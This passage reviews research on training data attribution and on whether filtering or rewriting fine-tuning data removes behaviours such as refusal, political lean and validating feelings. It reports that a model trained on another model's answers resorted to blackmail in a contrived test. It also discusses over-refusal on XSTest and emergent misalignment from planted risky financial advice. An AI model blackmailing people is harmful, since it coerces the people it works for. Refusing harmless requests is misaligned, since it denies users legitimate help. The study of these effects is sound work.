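If two methods both predicted retraining well, they would have to rank the training data similarly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 language models fine-tuned with LoRA, scoring 1,000 training documents for each. The methods used gradients, internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Rankings from different types of method had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. A quick text search therefore may not shortlist the examples that a gradient method would find.

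More surprisingly, the average rank correlation between gradient similarity and Hessian-based influence functions was also negligible. Yet two documents' gradient similarity scores usually predicted which one the influence functions would score higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the Hessian correction changes the scores but preserves information about relative importance.

The design of their test suggests a less reassuring explanation, that the two methods agree on some queries and rank the documents in nearly opposite orders on others. For each query, they fitted a classifier whose only input was the difference between two documents' scores under one method. Such a classifier can learn only whether the other method ranks documents in the same order or the reverse order, so predicting 75% of pairs correctly means a fairly strong correlation for that query, positive or negative. If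 the average is still near zero, some of those correlations must be positive and others negative.

If the two methods rank the examples for a query in opposite orders, a developer using one method would first delete the examples that a developer using the other would keep. The study included no retraining, so its results don't show which method would be right.

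## Behaviours that removing the top-ranked examples does not remove

Even a ranking that perfectly predicts the effects of retraining is of little use if no group of examples small enough to delete is responsible for the behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee found signs of this in OLMo 3 7B. For six of the seven fine-tuning habits they studied, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones, though they had expected removal to make most such habits fade.

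They started from the checkpoint after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For OLMo 3, this stage uses 100 billion tokens and focuses on maths, code, instruction following and reasoning. To reduce the compute needed for retraining, they trained rank-64 LoRA matrices on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the official SFT data. They chose seven behaviours that the fine-tuned model showed more than the mid-trained one: using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, taking positions friendly to the Chinese government, telling upset users that their feelings are valid, and refusing potentially harmful requests.

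They scored every document for each behaviour in four ways:

- *EK-FAC.* The usual influence score, which took about two hours to compute on eight H200 processors.
- *Activations.* The cosine between how fine-tuning changed the activations on a document and how it changed them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.
- *Probe.* Its training data were answers that show the behaviour strongly and answers that avoid it, both by a larger OLMo model.
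- *LLM judge.* Gemini 3 Flash read each document and scored it from −5 to 5.

For each ranking, they removed the top 10% or 25% of the documents, retrained from the mid-trained checkpoint, and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the retrained model's answers to 100 questions per behaviour.

Only refusal clearly became less common. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that training run had largely failed to produce an assistant, and the model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too. Removing more and more of the judge's top-ranked examples reduced two-sided answers no faster than removing examples at random.

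### Habits that survived

The phrase "your feelings are valid" should have been easy to remove, because only about 50 of the 25,000 documents (0.2%) contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Yet removing 10% of the data (2,500 documents) did not change how often the model validated feelings. Each ranking may not have placed all 50 documents in its top 2,500, so deleting them by keyword would have been a cleaner test. The judge's instructions may also have been a poor fit, because the judge was instructed to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging.

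The result for bold type doesn't depend on a ranking. Rosser and Lee removed every bold marker from the training text and retrained, and the share of answers with bold type did not fall. This is hard to explain, since the model was now learning from answers without any bold, and an independent replication would be useful.

Training the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still produced six of the seven behaviours, although bold type and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mix. If coding problems are enough to produce a liberal lean, deleting documents about politics is unlikely to remove it.

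Refusal did not increase after training on code. Adding back the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse more often than the one trained on the full mix without its top 10%. This confirms that refusal, apparently unlike the other behaviours, depends on particular documents.

### A control with risky financial advice

These failures could mean that the scoring methods didn't work. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They used each ranking to choose half of the mixture to remove, then retrained the model and sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions.

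| Ranking used for removal | Finance examples removed | Finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe clearly work here, and the judge's instructions differed from the earlier ones only in the description of the behaviour, so the failures on OLMo's habits are probably not due to a simple mistake in the code or the prompts. But this task is much easier. Half of the data was harmful, and all of the harmful data was about finance, so a method could pass just by detecting financial advice, as with other planted examples.

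EK-FAC removed 191 more finance examples than the activation method did, but the retrained model gave misaligned answers about twice as often. The finance examples that EK-FAC left behind seem to have done more damage than those the activation method left, which is the opposite of what an influence score should achieve. With about 800 answers per model, sampling noise can't easily explain the six-point gap, although variation between training runs might account for part of it. EK-FAC and random removal differ by less than two points, which is well within the noise. Paulo and colleagues got a clearer effect from EK-FAC on bad advice, using a query that weighted many sampled answers by their alignment, so the method may be able to do better than it did here.

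### How much weight the study can bear

This was an exploratory project with few training runs, and the researchers picked the behaviours by hand. The small LoRA run also produced a rather poor assistant. By their own measure, 49% of its answers were usable assistant replies, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the official SFT model. Full fine-tuning might teach these behaviours more firmly, which might make the responsible documents easier to find.

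A weak assistant also makes the scores harder to interpret. Models that scored lower on the behaviours often scored lower on general usefulness too, so filtering can appear to work because the model has become worse at answering questions. This clearly happened with the probe and ethical frameworks. The objection applies less to the cases where filtering failed, because a damaged assistant would have made filtering look more effective.

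### Taught by everything, or already there

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Almost every fine-tuning document may contribute a little to the behaviour, or the mid-trained model may already have the behaviour as part of an assistant persona, which fine-tuning only elicits.

Filtering would do little to remove a habit whose teaching is spread across many documents. Suppose the strength of the habit after training on $n$ documents is $n/(n+1{,}000)$, whichever documents they are. It is 0.96 with all 25,000, still 0.96 after removing 10%, and 0.95 after removing 25%. All the documents are equally influential, so no ranking can beat random removal. The documents can also replace one another, which is an example of the non-additive effects discussed earlier.

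Elicitation makes nearly the same predictions, since almost any chat data could bring out the persona. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at the model before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's mid-training data include Tulu 3, a source of the later SFT data, so by then the model has already been trained on assistant answers. But before fine-tuning, its answers often stray from the question, which could hide the behaviours. When Rosser and Lee started its reasoning with "Okay," or counted only its usable answers, it behaved more like the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. A substantial difference remained for bold type, refusal and validating feelings, the three behaviours that training on code had produced least.

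In another test, researchers cut off the official SFT model's answers just before the behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained model continue them. For most behaviours, the mid-trained model continued in much the same way as the SFT model. Refusal and validating feelings were the exceptions, so fine-tuning probably did teach those two.

Other work makes it plausible that narrow data can bring out a broad persona. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that base models fine-tuned on a single task, such as writing poems or solving school maths problems, then followed instructions more generally.

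However, mid-training can't be the only source. Rosser and Lee repeated the run from the checkpoint before mid-training. That checkpoint gave usable answers only 0.6% of the time, but after training for four times as long, it showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better in this run, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow slice of the data reproduced less of the full model's behaviour. This fits the idea that mid-training supplied part of the persona. The rest must come from pretraining or the fine-tuning data, but the experiment doesn't show which.

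Validating feelings is also hard to classify as either taught or elicited. It looks taught, but filtering the data for the mid-trained model did not reduce it. The teaching may be spread across many documents, or the ranking may have missed the right ones.

Other work also offers some evidence for diffuse teaching. Blank and colleagues think it explains why the probe method failed on sycophancy even when they removed 60,000 preference pairs, though the ranking may have been poor. The clearest case is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text, such as a preference for certain animals from sequences of numbers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested attribution on this case, since a judge would see no sign of the trait in the text, and found that it did not reliably filter out the trait.

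A trait can also be hard to filter out because it is broad, even when it comes from a small part of the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) modified a small subset of a DPO dataset to teach a model various traits, then tried to keep the model from learning them. For broad, diffuse traits, filtering out individual tokens was less reliable than changing the reward or steering the model's activations during training.

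### Changing who wrote the answers

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) separates teaching from elicitation more directly. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's fine-tuning prompts and changed only the source of the answers. The model trained on answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro often doubted that the year was 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither trait persisted when the researchers used OLMo's original answers, which came from other models. If any chat data could elicit these traits from the base model, both sets of answers should have elicited them. A third trait, expressing distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong, hardly depended on which model wrote the answers.

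They then looked for the prompts responsible for the confusion about dates, and found 734 out of 10,000 where at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion, so they had found the right prompts, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect. Google DeepMind's explanation is that related or milder behaviour in the remaining answers still causes the confusion.

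They found the same contrast for blackmail with 540 role-play prompts. That result is harder to interpret, because almost every swap they tried changed the blackmail rate, and OLMo may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. The work is an informal research update, and it isn't fully independent of Rosser and Lee's, since Josh Engels wrote it and also helped supervise their project.

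### Rewriting influential examples

Deleting an example removes its push on the parameters, while rewriting its answer also adds a push in the opposite direction. If an answer pushes a parameter by 1 towards a behaviour and its replacement pushes by 3 away from it, deletion changes the total by 1 and rewriting changes it by 4. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports a similar contrast in DPO, where swapping the labels of the probe's top 30,000 pairs worked better than removing them.

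Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these interventions on the same influence-selected examples. Their main behaviour was a desirable one, abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. A positive score here therefore means that an example promotes abstention. The experiment had four steps:

1. Build a query from 300 unanswerable questions, each with a short answer that declines.
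2. Score 64,000 SFT examples with EK-FAC and select the 1,600 highest-ranked and the 1,600 lowest-ranked, each 2.5% of the data.
3. Delete each group, double its weight in training, or keep its prompts and replace the answers. The new answers either declined to answer or expressed willingness to comply.
4. Retrain from the same base model with the data in the same order, and do the same with random groups of equal size.

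Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Neither was reliably more effective than making the same change to random examples, and some effects went in the wrong direction. Changing more examples or using other weights didn't help. Rewriting examples moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and the effect generally grew with the number of examples rewritten. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on answers rewritten to decline.

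| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The random control is needed because 1,600 new examples of declining to answer could raise abstention wherever they appear. Rewriting random examples did raise it slightly in most of the models, but rewriting the selected examples raised it further. Rewriting also led to some unnecessary abstention. In OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77% to 71% after rewriting the highest-ranked examples and to 68% after rewriting the lowest-ranked.

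Prompts from both ends of the ranking are good for teaching abstention, whatever their original answers taught. A high-ranked example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer declines. A low-ranked one asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the answer compares them confidently. In the 1-billion-parameter model, when the new answers declined, selecting examples by the absolute value of their scores worked about as well as selecting the lowest-ranked ones.

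So the success of rewriting doesn't show that the scores correctly identify causes. Luo and colleagues say that rewriting does not test the influence formula, which predicts the effect of changing an example's weight. The scores predicted that effect badly, but they did find prompts where a different answer has a large effect. They were better at this than a probe, whose top examples often already declined, leaving less to change. In the smallest model they also did better than GradCos, the plain dot product and TRAK, one of the few results that favour the curvature correction for this kind of behaviour.

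The pattern was similar for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On one set of harmful jailbreak prompts, replacing the answers in the highest-ranked examples with refusals raised the safety score from 0.792 to 0.880. Doing the same to random examples gave 0.795, and deleting the highest-ranked examples gave 0.784. On XSTest, which tests for exaggerated refusal of harmless requests, replacing the highest-ranked examples' answers with refusals cut the score from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues attribute this drop to over-refusal. That is likely, but replacing the answers with compliant ones also gave 0.252, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of error increased.

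Filtering probably fails in some cases because it deletes examples instead of changing their answers. In both the abstention and the date-confusion experiments, changing the answers to a small group of prompts worked when deleting the group did not. Changing answers can also help with diffuse teaching and elicitation, because new answers can teach an alternative even if no specific document caused the old behaviour. But this requires knowing what the better answer is. A stock reply is enough for abstention and refusal, while there is no obvious template for an answer without a political lean.

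The bold-type result doesn't fit this account. Stripping the bold markers was also a form of rewriting, and it covered all of the data rather than 2.5%. If the result holds up, some behaviours persist even when every training answer shows the alternative.
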